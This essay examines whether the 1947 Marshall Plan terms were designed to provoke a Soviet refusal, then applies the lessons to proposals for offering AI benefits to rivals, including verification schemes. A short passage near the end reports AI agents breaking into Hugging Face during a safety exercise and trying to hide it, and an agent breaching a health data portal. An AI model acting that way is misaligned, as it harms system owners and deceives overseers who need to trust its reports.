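In one of the replies printed in the same issue, Trachtenberg accepted that the Soviet Union "was to be excluded from the Plan", but he did not believe that Washington was seriously trying to take Eastern Europe away from it. He pointed to how little the Americans did there. Their first paramilitary operation in the region, in Albania in October 1949, involved only a handful of people and ended in disaster. In early 1948 Washington felt too weak to send troops to mainland Italy even if the communists seized power there illegally. Trachtenberg also noted that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe criticise Taubman for calling the plan primarily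 defensive, yet they too conclude that Washington's chief concern was rebuilding Western Europe.

Bischof (2005) was harsher in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, complaining that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe had ignored Germany, where partition was already under way. The American deputy military governor, General Lucius Clay, had stopped reparations deliveries to the Soviet zone in May 1946, and the British and American zones had operated as a single economic area since January 1947. Bischof added that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe had no new Soviet evidence that Stalin was in a cooperative mood.

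His most useful objection is that they treat Washington as united. Kindleberger and another State Department economist, Walt Rostow, promoted an economic organisation for all of Europe, and Kindleberger had pushed for a Europe-wide programme since 1946. The department's political officers for Europe opposed the idea. Bischof credits Kindleberger and others with getting the Europe-wide approach into Marshall's speech. If so, some of the people behind the universal offer wanted it for its own sake, though they could still be glad when Moscow declined, as Kindleberger later was.

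The 2005 exchange involved less disagreement than its tone suggests. Bischof conceded that the Western powers wanted Moscow to be the one to refuse, and neither he nor Trachtenberg claimed that Washington wanted the Soviet Union to take part. They disagreed with Cox and Kennedy-Pipe mainly about American aims in Eastern Europe and who deserves the blame for the Cold War.

Benn Steil's *The Marshall Plan: Dawn of the Cold War* (2018) treats the plan as central to the collapse of US-Soviet relations, and follows Stalin's efforts to defeat it through the Prague takeover and the Berlin blockade. That history is good evidence of how threatening Stalin found the plan, but it can't show that anyone wrote the terms to provoke him, because he would have found an effective recovery programme threatening whatever the intent behind its terms.

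### Who expected a refusal?

Kennan probably meant the offer to be refused, though the clearest evidence comes from his 1953 interview. In 1947 he was more tentative. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe quote a British report from Washington of 25 June 1947 in which Kennan said that if Soviet or satellite participation "on reasonable terms" proved impossible, the United States would turn to a western project as a "pis-aller", or last resort. They cite this to show that the programme would go ahead without Moscow. But Kennan spoke of refusal only as a possibility, and people do not normally describe the outcome they want as a last resort. He may have been being diplomatic, but he had little need to be with the British, who hoped for a refusal themselves.

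The evidence about what Marshall expected is conflicting. The American diplomat Averell Harriman said Marshall was "confident that the Russians would not accept", but Marshall himself told Price and Foulke that the Soviets had come close to joining. After Prague withdrew, he also said he had believed all along that Moscow would not let Czechoslovakia take part. Marshall made both remarks after he knew the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having foreseen it. His claim that the Soviets nearly joined is less open to this doubt because it made him look less far-sighted.

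Clayton's and Bevin's remarks in London show that by 26 June both thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to take part, even though Molotov had already accepted the invitation to Paris. It is harder to tell what Bidault expected.

Other officials were less sure. James Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, feared that Moscow would join and wreck the plan. Some intelligence supported this fear. In January 1947 the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, had listed eight recent cases of accommodating Soviet behaviour, including concessions over the disputed city of Trieste and over the veto in the United Nations. On the day of Truman's speech in March, the embassy in Moscow was still reporting a "less aggressive international position".

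Events that spring made a Soviet refusal seem more likely. The foreign ministers' conference in Moscow failed, and the Hungarian communists forced Ferenc Nagy from office. On the morning of the Harvard speech, Truman told reporters that the situation in Hungary was "outrageous". Bischof notes that this remark drew more press coverage than Marshall's offer. By June most of the planners probably thought a refusal more likely than not, but few can have been certain.

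### Who hoped for one?

Bevin wanted the Soviets to stay out. Shortly after the three-power talks, he told the cabinet that it was better to have them "definitely out than half-heartedly in". He argued that inside the programme they could have played the Trojan horse and ruined Europe's chances of getting American help. He had an obvious reason to present the failed talks as a success, but he had already expressed the same wish to Caffery on 18 June, two weeks earlier.

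Bidault had told Caffery the same, though his efforts to find a compromise in Paris make his wishes harder to read.

The case that American officials shared this hope is weaker than Cox and Kennedy-Pipe suggest. They write that the American ambassador, Caffery, reassured Bevin and Bidault that the offer was "little more than window dressing". They seem to have reversed the roles, since Parrish cites the same cable and says the two ministers reassured Caffery. "Window dressing" is also Parrish's own phrase, and he applies it to the British and French invitation to Molotov rather than to Marshall's offer. If Parrish is right, the cable contains an admission by two European ministers but none by an American.

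Marshall and Clayton both had good reasons to hope the Soviet Union would refuse. Harriman recalled that Marshall knew Congress would have killed the plan if the Soviet Union had tried to take part, and Clayton wanted quick action. But these reasons are not evidence that either man did hope for a refusal, and Marshall also had a reason to fear one, because it might have frightened smaller countries away from the programme.

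### Did anyone choose the terms to keep Moscow out?

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe quote Kennan as writing that the United States had made the offer to the Soviet Union "with the intention that it would be turned down". If he wrote this while he was planning the programme, it would nearly settle whether he meant the offer to be refused.

However, the quotation does not seem to come from the source cited for it. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe cite a single page of the State Department's published papers for both this sentence and another, about satellite countries that would either exclude themselves or stop orienting their economies exclusively towards the Soviet Union. The second sentence matches the planning staff's paper of 23 May, but the first refers in the past tense to "the Marshall Plan", which nobody had yet offered or named on that date. The cited page also comes before the Harvard speech in the volume.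 The quotation may come from something Kennan wrote later, or it may be another writer's summary mistakenly put in quotation marks. Until someone traces it, it is weak evidence.

The sentence that does match the May paper is about Moscow's allies, who could either change their trade policy or stay out. Kennan's staff was willing to accept either outcome, so it did not design the offer to make them stay out.

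Clayton is a harder case because dividing the aid into an emergency phase and a long-term phase left very little for Moscow. He discussed this division with Bevin between 24 and 26 June, within days of Molotov's acceptance of the invitation to Paris. The timing looks suspicious, but the outline of the two phases came from the British note, and Clayton told Bevin that Washington had not discussed it. If anyone divided the aid this way in order to leave Moscow with nothing, it was probably someone in London.

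The division was also useful after the Soviet Union had left the talks. On 9 September the acting Secretary of State, Robert Lovett, told an advisory committee that Europe would need food and fuel that winter in any event, according to the State Department's *Development of programs for interim and long-term aid*. The department was therefore considering an emergency programme for certain countries, followed by a larger recovery programme. By then it had no Soviet application to fend off, so the two phases evidently had another purpose.

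Bevin had a motive to make the terms unacceptable, and he had an opportunity, since Britain and France proposed the steering committee that Molotov rejected. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe also cite the historian Anne Deighton, who argues that after the London talks Bevin's top priority was to keep the Soviets out. In Paris he reminded Molotov that debtors do not usually set the terms for their creditors.

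Yet Britain offered the Soviet Union a seat on the committee, and Bevin joined Bidault in giving Molotov assurances about sovereignty. These assurances may have been insincere, but they made the proposal easier for Molotov to accept, so Bevin took some risk in giving them if he wanted a refusal. He may have been content to keep a condition that was hard for Moscow to accept without having chosen it for that reason.

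Marshall is the least likely of the five to have designed a refusal. He remembered insisting on including the Soviet Union against his advisers' wishes, although the planning papers cast doubt on part of that memory. When asked which countries he meant, he said aid was open to all those "west of Asia", according to Bischof. He could have left the point vague, as he had at Harvard.

The following table gives a judgement for each man, and covers only the Soviet Union.

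| Planner | Expected a refusal? | Hoped for one? | Chose terms to cause one? | Accepted one as a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennan | Probably | Unclear | Not shown | Yes, with a western programme as the fallback |
| Clayton | Probably | Possibly | Not shown | Yes, he promised to support Britain without Moscow |
| Marshall | Evidence conflicts | Unclear | Unlikely | Yes, he asked for "a number, if not all" of the nations |
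| Bevin | Probably | Yes | Possible, but not shown | Yes |
| Bidault | Unclear | Yes, at least in June | Unlikely | Yes, he promised to continue without Moscow |

### Moscow's allies

The planners had different aims for Eastern Europe. The officials who met on 28 May wanted to let the region's governments join if they loosened their economic ties to Moscow, and Bevin expected some of them to take part. The reference article *Containment*, from American Foreign Relations, lists Kennan among those who saw the plan partly as a way to pull the Eastern bloc away from the Soviet Union.

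Congressional politics explains the demand for a joint programme better than it explains the condition about economic ties. Open trade across Europe would have made economic sense anyway, but the officials described the condition in terms of the Soviet Union, so Cox and Kennedy-Pipe are right that it had a political aim.

The plan could win over Moscow's allies only if they accepted the offer, so planners who wanted to attract Czechoslovakia cannot have designed it to make Czechoslovakia decline. But the more attractive they made the offer to Prague, the more reason Stalin had to forbid it. An offer designed to win over a rival's allies can therefore make the rival refuse, even if nobody intended this.

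The planners don't seem to have relied much on this hope. Trachtenberg doubts that they took the plan very seriously as a way to loosen Soviet control, because they knew that Moscow could stop its allies from joining and were not surprised when it did. He notes that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe themselves say that Acheson called the withdrawal of both the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia "the desired result". If they are right, Acheson cared less about including Czechoslovakia than the officials at the May meeting did. Bischof thinks American officials would have been happy to include Eastern Europe but saw little chance of it, and could accept Soviet control there.

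In November 1947, Kennan's staff reported in the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation* that the communist advance in Western Europe had stopped, at least temporarily, and that the prospect of American aid was an important reason. They wrote that this halt was forcing Moscow to consolidate its hold on Eastern Europe. They may not have foreseen this effect in May, but once they recognised it, they did not treat it as an argument against the programme.

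### Why the terms cannot prove intent

The requirement for a joint programme is weak evidence that Washington wanted to exclude Moscow. Washington would have had congressional and economic reasons to require one even if it had no concerns about the Soviet Union.

American support for joint European bodies also predates the quarrel. *Soviet Cooperation in Solving Immediate European Economic Problems*, a State Department briefing paper for the 1945 Potsdam conference, recommended urging the Soviet Union to participate fully in several of them, including organisations for coal and inland transport. Officials did not see these bodies as a way to keep Moscow out. But running railways together is much less intrusive than reviewing a whole economy, so the paper does not show that officials expected Moscow to accept the 1947 terms.

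After Molotov left, Washington pressed the sixteen remaining countries harder for a joint programme. American Heritage writes that the United States prodded them heavily to avoid individual shopping lists, and in September they accepted six further American conditions. If Washington had demanded a joint programme only to repel the Soviet Union, it could have dropped the demand in July, so its persistence is strong evidence that the demand served other purposes. Some officials may still have valued the condition for economic reasons and also been pleased that Moscow would dislike it.

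Several kinds of evidence would make a stronger case for design:

- **A stated reason.** A draft or minute in which someone proposed a term because the Soviet Union would reject it. The planning staff's paper of 23 May comes closest, but it concerned Moscow's allies and allowed for their acceptance.
- **A rejected alternative.** A milder condition that would have satisfied Congress and the economists, but which officials turned down because Moscow might have accepted it. Molotov's combined list of national requests does not qualify, because Congress would probably have disliked it.
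- **A change after Molotov's acceptance.** Terms that became harsher once he had agreed to come to Paris. The two phases of aid fit the timing, but the French proposals became softer during the talks.
- **A term with no other use.** A condition that did nothing for recovery or for the vote in Congress. The demand that eastern countries reorient their trade is the nearest candidate, and it too had some economic purpose.

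Private papers could still change this assessment. Officials who wanted to avoid blame for dividing Europe had good reason not to record a plan to exclude Moscow, so the lack of a written plan is weaker evidence that none existed than it would be in an ordinary policy dispute. Still, Bevin and Bidault told an ambassador that they hoped for a refusal, and he reported it in a cable. Officials that frank about their hopes might also have left some trace of a plan.

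### What if Moscow had accepted?

The planners took a real risk. An open offer made it easier for France and Italy to join, but a Soviet acceptance might have wrecked the programme. Suppose they valued the political advantage of an open offer at 2 and the loss of the programme at 10, and let p be the chance that the Soviet Union would accept and wreck it. Compared with an offer to Western Europe alone, the open offer is worth:

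2 − 10p

If p is 10 percent, the open offer is worth 1 more than the western one. At 20 percent the two are equal, and at 30 percent the open offer is worth 1 less. These numbers are invented, but they show why the planners did not need to rig the terms if they were already confident of a refusal. Someone like Forrestal, who thought Moscow might well accept, had more reason to want terms it would refuse.

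#### Congress

Congress was the most obvious danger. Even with the Soviet Union out of the plan, the Republican senator Robert Taft called it a "global WPA", after the Depression-era agency that ran public works for the unemployed. Acheson recalled that the public and members of Congress always wanted to know, in the end, how the aid would block Soviet power. If the Soviet Union had been a recipient, the administration could not have made that case.

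Kennan said in 1953 that the United States would have asked the Soviets what they could contribute. That might have made their participation easier to defend, since Western Europe needed raw materials and food. But in the British report of June 1947, Kennan said the Soviet economy was in no state to make a substantial contribution.

#### The timetable

The sixteen countries took about ten weeks to write their report. Negotiating the peace treaties with Germany's smaller allies, in which the Soviet Union took part, had taken some fifteen months. At that pace, a recovery programme begun in July 1947 would have been ready in October 1948, about half a year after Congress authorised the first money.

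Europe could not have waited that long without other help. *Emergency Aid to Europe*, a newspaper report of 1 October 1947, said the region needed $580 million to get through the cold weather until March. The funds available until 1 December would support Western Europe only on a "starvation basis". In a statement in the same report, Truman said that the recovery programme would have no chance unless France and Italy got help to survive the winter as free nations.

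Washington could have limited the damage from slow negotiations by feeding people with emergency aid in the meantime. Lovett had recognised in September that such aid was necessary even without Soviet bargaining. A delay of a few months would therefore have been expensive but survivable, while a year's delay would have meant asking Congress for emergency money again without a recovery plan.

#### Germany

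Germany would have been the hardest problem to solve, because Moscow wanted both reparations and a veto over German questions. If the western governments had agreed, they could not have planned Europe's coal supply without Soviet consent. If they had refused, the quarrel that ended the Paris talks would have resumed inside the new organisation.

American officials were divided. According to Bischof, Clay and his staff opposed any reparations from current German production, while Kindleberger and the other economic advisers wanted a solution for Europe as a whole. If the Soviets had accepted, Marshall would have had to choose between these positions. Acceptance might also have slowed the merging of the western zones, which American policymakers already treated as the practical alternative to an agreement with Moscow.

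The effect of a Soviet acceptance would have depended heavily on how fully the Soviet Union cooperated. If it had shared its economic data, contributed grain and let its allies trade freely with the West, the United States would have achieved more than its planners thought possible, provided that Congress still paid. Bevin feared a half-hearted acceptance, in which Molotov joined the steering committee, promised little and objected to everything. Kindleberger had the same worry, and later said that the Soviet Union could have stifled the programme by joining it.

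#### Was there a contingency plan?

The western governments prepared for a refusal by agreeing to go ahead without Moscow. The only evidence in the record of how they would have handled an acceptance is Kennan's recollection that they would have discussed what the Soviets could contribute. That could have opened a negotiation, but it didn't address how much aid the Soviet Union would receive, how to persuade Congress or what to do about German reparations.

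Bohlen had seen part of the problem on 28 May, when he warned that it would be hard to leave the Economic Commission for Europe once talks there had begun. The same difficulty would have arisen in Paris if Molotov had joined the steering committee, because Britain and France would have had to expel him or leave their own organisation. Clayton had promised to support Bevin if the Soviet Union stayed out, but that promise did not cover the possibility that it would join and obstruct.

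## What the refusal implies for offers of AI benefits to rivals

Britain, France and the United States had planned for a Soviet refusal in 1947 but had barely planned for an acceptance. Anyone who offers AI benefits to a rival needs to consider both. By November 2026, a company chief, researchers and governments had proposed schemes for sharing AI's gains or managing its risks across borders. The schemes differ most in what happens to a state that refuses.

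### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The proposal closest to the Marshall Plan is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He wants democracies to form a global coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and spread AI's economic benefits faster, for example by harmonising how they approve new drugs. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

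The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei writes that ideally the entire world would join. But China would first have to change how it governs, and until then it would go without the chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the scheme Cold War logic "in AI clothing". The planners of 1947 also started with friendly states and allowed for others to join, but the Marshall Plan itself did nothing to countries that refused except leave them without aid.

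The idea goes back to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer the technology's benefits to more and more countries, until its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something similar that year in *Situational Awareness*. The United States would first secure a decisive lead, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for limits on its AI programme.

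Both men expected a rival to accept an offer of benefits once it knew it could not win. The Soviet case gives some reason to doubt this. Stalin could not match the money America was offering Czechoslovakia and Poland, so Soviet economic weakness made the offer more dangerous to him.

### Treaties and joint laboratories

Researchers have mostly treated AI benefits as a reward for joining an international safety agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of development. It also cites Claire Dennis and colleagues, who suggest that leading states might like this arrangement because it could increase their share of the world market. The review also discusses a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify states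 that comply with its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A state that refused to take part would lose some of this trade as well as the benefits.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty under which a single multinational body would work on advanced AI, a global moratorium would apply elsewhere, and all signatories would share the benefits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could bring AI to societies unable to build it. More speculatively, the collaborative could also give states legitimate access to powerful systems, so that falling behind in a race would matter less.

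That last idea is the most relevant to a rival because it addresses the fear of losing. The others mainly explain why a country with little AI of its own would want to join. A country in second place would be giving up its chance of leading by joining.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has already founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

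Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". A day after the signing, he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The agreement's reported principles are general, such as consultation, shared benefit and the purposes of the UN Charter. Press accounts mention neither inspections nor a penalty for staying out.

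WAICO, China's AI organisation, reverses the roles of 1947, since the United States is now the rival that can decline. If it declined, it would lose little. China would also lose little, because it mostly hopes to win over other countries. WAICO resembles the trade agreements that Moscow offered its allies after refusing American aid, except that China set it up without waiting for an American offer.

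### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after their last one (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At a summit in Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China said the talks were about AI's "risks and benefits".

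So far the US and Chinese governments have concentrated on risks. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

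Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead. The dialogue is therefore not yet an offer of AI benefits. Washington does let China buy some American chips under licence, which is closer to such an offer.

| Proposal | What a rival would get | What it would have to do | If it refuses |
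|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Chips, trade and mutual defence | Meet standards on safety and repression | It stays cut off from chips |
| MAGIC | A share of the benefits and a say in development | Give up its own most advanced projects | The moratorium has a large gap |
| WAICO | Membership and cooperation; training for developing countries | Accept general principles | No announced penalty |
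| US–China dialogue | Incident warnings and testing methods | Report incidents above an agreed threshold | Both sides lose the channel |

The Marshall Plan was harder for Moscow to accept because of the disclosure it required, the question of who would control a joint body, its pull on Soviet allies, and doubt about whether the aid would arrive. Each of these obstacles has a counterpart in AI. The design changes suggested here are inferred from the Soviet case, and none of the AI proposals depends on them.

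### Inspecting data centres and models

Molotov had orders not to let the other ministers in Paris assess any country's resources. Inspectors checking an AI agreement might want to count chips, visit data centres and find out which models a state was training. A government could lose more from these inspections than the Soviet Union would have lost from an assessment of its resources. Inspectors might discover military projects, and anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the model itself.

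Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes very close inspection. He wants AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can catch up, and to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check that they do. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how companies train them, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

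Such an arrangement can work within one country, where a company and its evaluators answer to the same courts. It would be much harder to extend to a rival. Beijing is unlikely to let American evaluators work in its laboratories, and Washington is just as unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work at Anthropic.

An offering state could make a rival more likely to accept its offer by inspecting only what it needs to check a particular promise. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes one way to do this. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records that let it prove how it had produced that model. Inspectors would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build a secret stock. Shavit designed the system to keep the models and training data confidential.

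This would give the offering state less certainty than evaluators inside the laboratory could. It might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or a model trained legally and then used for a forbidden purpose. The United States would also have to accept these checks. It holds about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China holds 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so equal rules would cover about five times as much American capacity as Chinese.

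Britain and France wanted every participant in the joint programme to report its resources. A state offering AI benefits could instead require more disclosure for benefits that are easier to misuse. It would not need to inspect a recipient's data centres before sharing a new medicine, but it would have more reason to ask questions before shipping chips that could also be used to train weapons systems.

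### Who controls a joint body

Britain and France offered Moscow a seat on the steering committee, but Molotov expected them and their friends to dominate it. A rival would have the same worry about an AI body designed by the leading state. Each government also prefers a forum that suits it. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

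The rival would find it easier to join a body with narrow powers and equal control. The US–China dialogue is one example, since neither government can use it to direct the other's AI industry. Even a body this limited needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by VOA, says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The governments also have to send the right people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the May 2024 talks as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

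Under equal control, the leading state would lose much of its influence over how other countries used the benefits. An uncooperative rival could also block decisions, as Bevin had feared the Soviets would, and the leader could not easily leave. The founders of an AI body could address this by having its mandate expire after two or three years unless both sides renewed it, but a short mandate would make the rival less sure of continuing to receive the benefits.

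### The pull on a rival's partners

Stalin could not let Czechoslovakia take part in a programme that might draw it towards the West. Amodei's coalition would deliberately draw countries in the same way, by making membership more attractive and exclusion less so. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would go further and make third countries choose whom to trade with. American officials had set a similar condition for Moscow's allies in May 1947.

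Indonesia already has to deal with both powers. It signed the WAICO agreement in July. In November the US government began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the rule should stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

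A leader that wants its rival to accept could let third countries join both sides' programmes without requiring them to loosen their ties with the rival. It could also talk to the rival before making offers to the rival's partners. Marshall did neither, and Moscow learned of his speech from the newspapers.

One drawback is that the rival's firms might use chips in a neutral country, as American officials suspect is already happening. The leader would also lose a way to pressure governments that tried to deal with both sides. It could limit the damage by starting with benefits that are hard to pass on in a harmful form, such as training courses or medical research.

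The analogy is weaker here. Stalin could make Czechoslovakia withdraw in a day, which helped make refusal attractive, but Xi has no comparable hold over Indonesia or Kazakhstan. If China turned down an American offer, some of its partners might accept anyway. That would give China a reason to join, so that it could influence the terms, and a reason to make a better offer of its own. The 5,000 training places are a small example of such an offer, although China may have had other motives.

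### Would the benefits keep coming?

In June 1947 nobody could tell Molotov how much money Congress would vote. A state that accepts an offer of AI benefits has to worry about every later delivery as well as the first. A new president might cancel the programme, or a company might close its service to foreign users. The leading state's motives could also change. While the two sides are close in capability, the leading state gains from its rival's restraint, but if it pulls far ahead it may see no need to keep sharing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side has good reason to make a promise now and to break it later.

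American chip sales to China show how quickly such terms can change. China may buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, if the US Commerce Department approves. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to firms with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. In November Nvidia said that, despite these approvals, it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The new rule for third countries took effect that same week, on the day Trump and Xi met. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

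Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for H200s from China to the country's efforts to develop its own chips. Unreliable supply could be another reason, since a company that expects Washington to change the rules has good cause to buy elsewhere. But the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest considerable interest from Chinese firms, so low demand may not explain much of the shortfall.

An example with invented numbers shows how much reliability can matter. Suppose a leader promises benefits worth 10 over ten years, and the rival would have to give up projects of its own worth 5. In the first version, the programme has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year, including the first, and never returns once it ends.

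| Terms of the offer | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal yearly instalments, 80 percent survival | 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰ | 3.6 |
| The same instalments, 95 percent survival | 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ | 7.6 |
| Half at once, the rest in instalments, 80 percent survival | 5 + (0.5 × 3.6) | 6.8 |

The rival would turn down the first version even though the promised benefits are worth twice what it would give up. It would accept if the leader made the programme more reliable, perhaps by putting it into law or a treaty. Delivering half the benefits at the start would also be enough, even if the programme remained just as likely to end.

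Early delivery makes an offer more trustworthy to the rival, but it also takes away the leader's means of enforcement. Once the rival has the chips or a model's weights, the leader can no longer withhold them if the rival cheats. If the model instead runs on the leader's computers, the leader can cut off access at any time. The two sides could reduce the risk of early delivery by exchanging smaller steps, with a delivery of chips after each successful inspection. Neither would then lose too much if the other stopped, but each would still have a reason to cheat near the end.

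A law or treaty has a different drawback, which is that the leader has to win a political argument at home before making the offer. Marshall put off that argument until after his offer, which left Molotov with nothing definite to accept.

### Does the leader want a coalition or a settlement?

How a leader should make these choices depends on what it wants. If it mainly wants to build a coalition, a rival's refusal can help, as Moscow's helped Truman in Congress and Bidault at home. If China rejected an open invitation to a coalition, other countries might find it easier to join without seeming to take sides.

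Amodei's June proposal fits this first aim. He writes that even if some countries never join, the coalition would leave democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules for AI.

If the leader instead wants a settlement with the rival, a refusal is a failure, even if the offer wins over third countries. Amodei's September plan partly serves this aim, because its third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to keep the restrictions on advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could see this as a request to slow down while staying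 behind. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Novikov had interpreted Marshall's offer similarly.

Law and philosophy scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026) address this objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it means permanent second place, and they think the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

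The threat could work because it would add a penalty for refusing, and the Soviet Union faced no comparable penalty in 1947. It could also backfire. Stalin already believed that the western powers wanted to isolate the Soviet Union, and a threat would have strengthened that belief. If Washington threatened China, it would at least have to say what would make it stop and offer terms under which China could catch up or share the lead. Otherwise Beijing would have little reason to think accepting would make it safer.

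The same terms cannot work equally well for building a coalition and for reaching a settlement with the rival. A coalition builder wants to attract the rival's partners, for example, while someone seeking a settlement has to reassure the rival about those partners. A leader who mixes the two aims may end up with a coalition instead of a settlement, as happened in 1947.

Whether a leader has planned for an acceptance is better evidence of its aim than whether the rival dislikes the terms, since a leader can expect a refusal without hoping for one or designing the offer to produce one. A leader that had planned for an acceptance would know how many chips it would deliver, which models the rival could use and who would pay. Brookings lists China's access to American models and the link between the dialogue and chip controls among the unanswered questions. Washington therefore seems no better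 prepared for China to accept an offer than it was for the Soviet Union to accept one, though it has not made China a comparable offer.

### A rival that can build its own

The Soviet Union could not print dollars or quickly replace American machinery, whereas China can build its own AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched the recent American reasoning model o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that this was a reason for the United States to collaborate with China.

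People disagree about how far behind China is now. Bessent says it is probably many years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Whether China accepts or refuses an offer of AI benefits depends more on that belief than on the true gap.

American restrictions may also reduce the value of a later offer. InfoCom reports that Nvidia has told investors its exclusion from the Chinese data centre market helped its competitors gain more customers and developers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but Huawei did present a new system for linking large numbers of chips at the Shanghai conference in July. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) also argue that the restrictions are helping China become self-sufficient. If they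 are right, an offer of chips will be worth less to China each year that Washington waits.

A rival that needs an offer less will probably demand better terms, and it may also have more to give up. Marshall asked the Soviet Union for information and cooperation, whereas MAGIC would require China to stop building its most advanced AI, which it may regard as vital to its security. For both reasons, a refusal seems more likely now than it was in 1947.

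Strength can also make a rival more willing to join. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The Soviet Union had joined this body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, by the time it began work in 1957. By then the Soviets had their own bombs and reactors and did not depend on American help, so they could join as a leading nuclear power, with much less reason than in 1947 to fear becoming subordinate.

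### A shared fear of losing control

The United States and the Soviet Union feared different things in 1947. A hungry winter in France was a disaster for the Americans but no direct danger to the Soviet Union. By contrast, an AI system that escaped human control could harm both the United States and China, whichever built it.

Recent incidents have made this danger more concrete. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Washington and Beijing both say they are concerned. Xi called in Shenzhen for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US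 think tank, says in ThePrint that the Chinese side has worried about whether Washington regulates its most advanced models well enough.

A shared danger gives a rival another reason not to refuse. Molotov could leave Paris and lose only the aid and some influence over the new bloc. If China or the United States left an agreement on AI safety, it would still be exposed to accidents in the other's laboratories and would know less about them.

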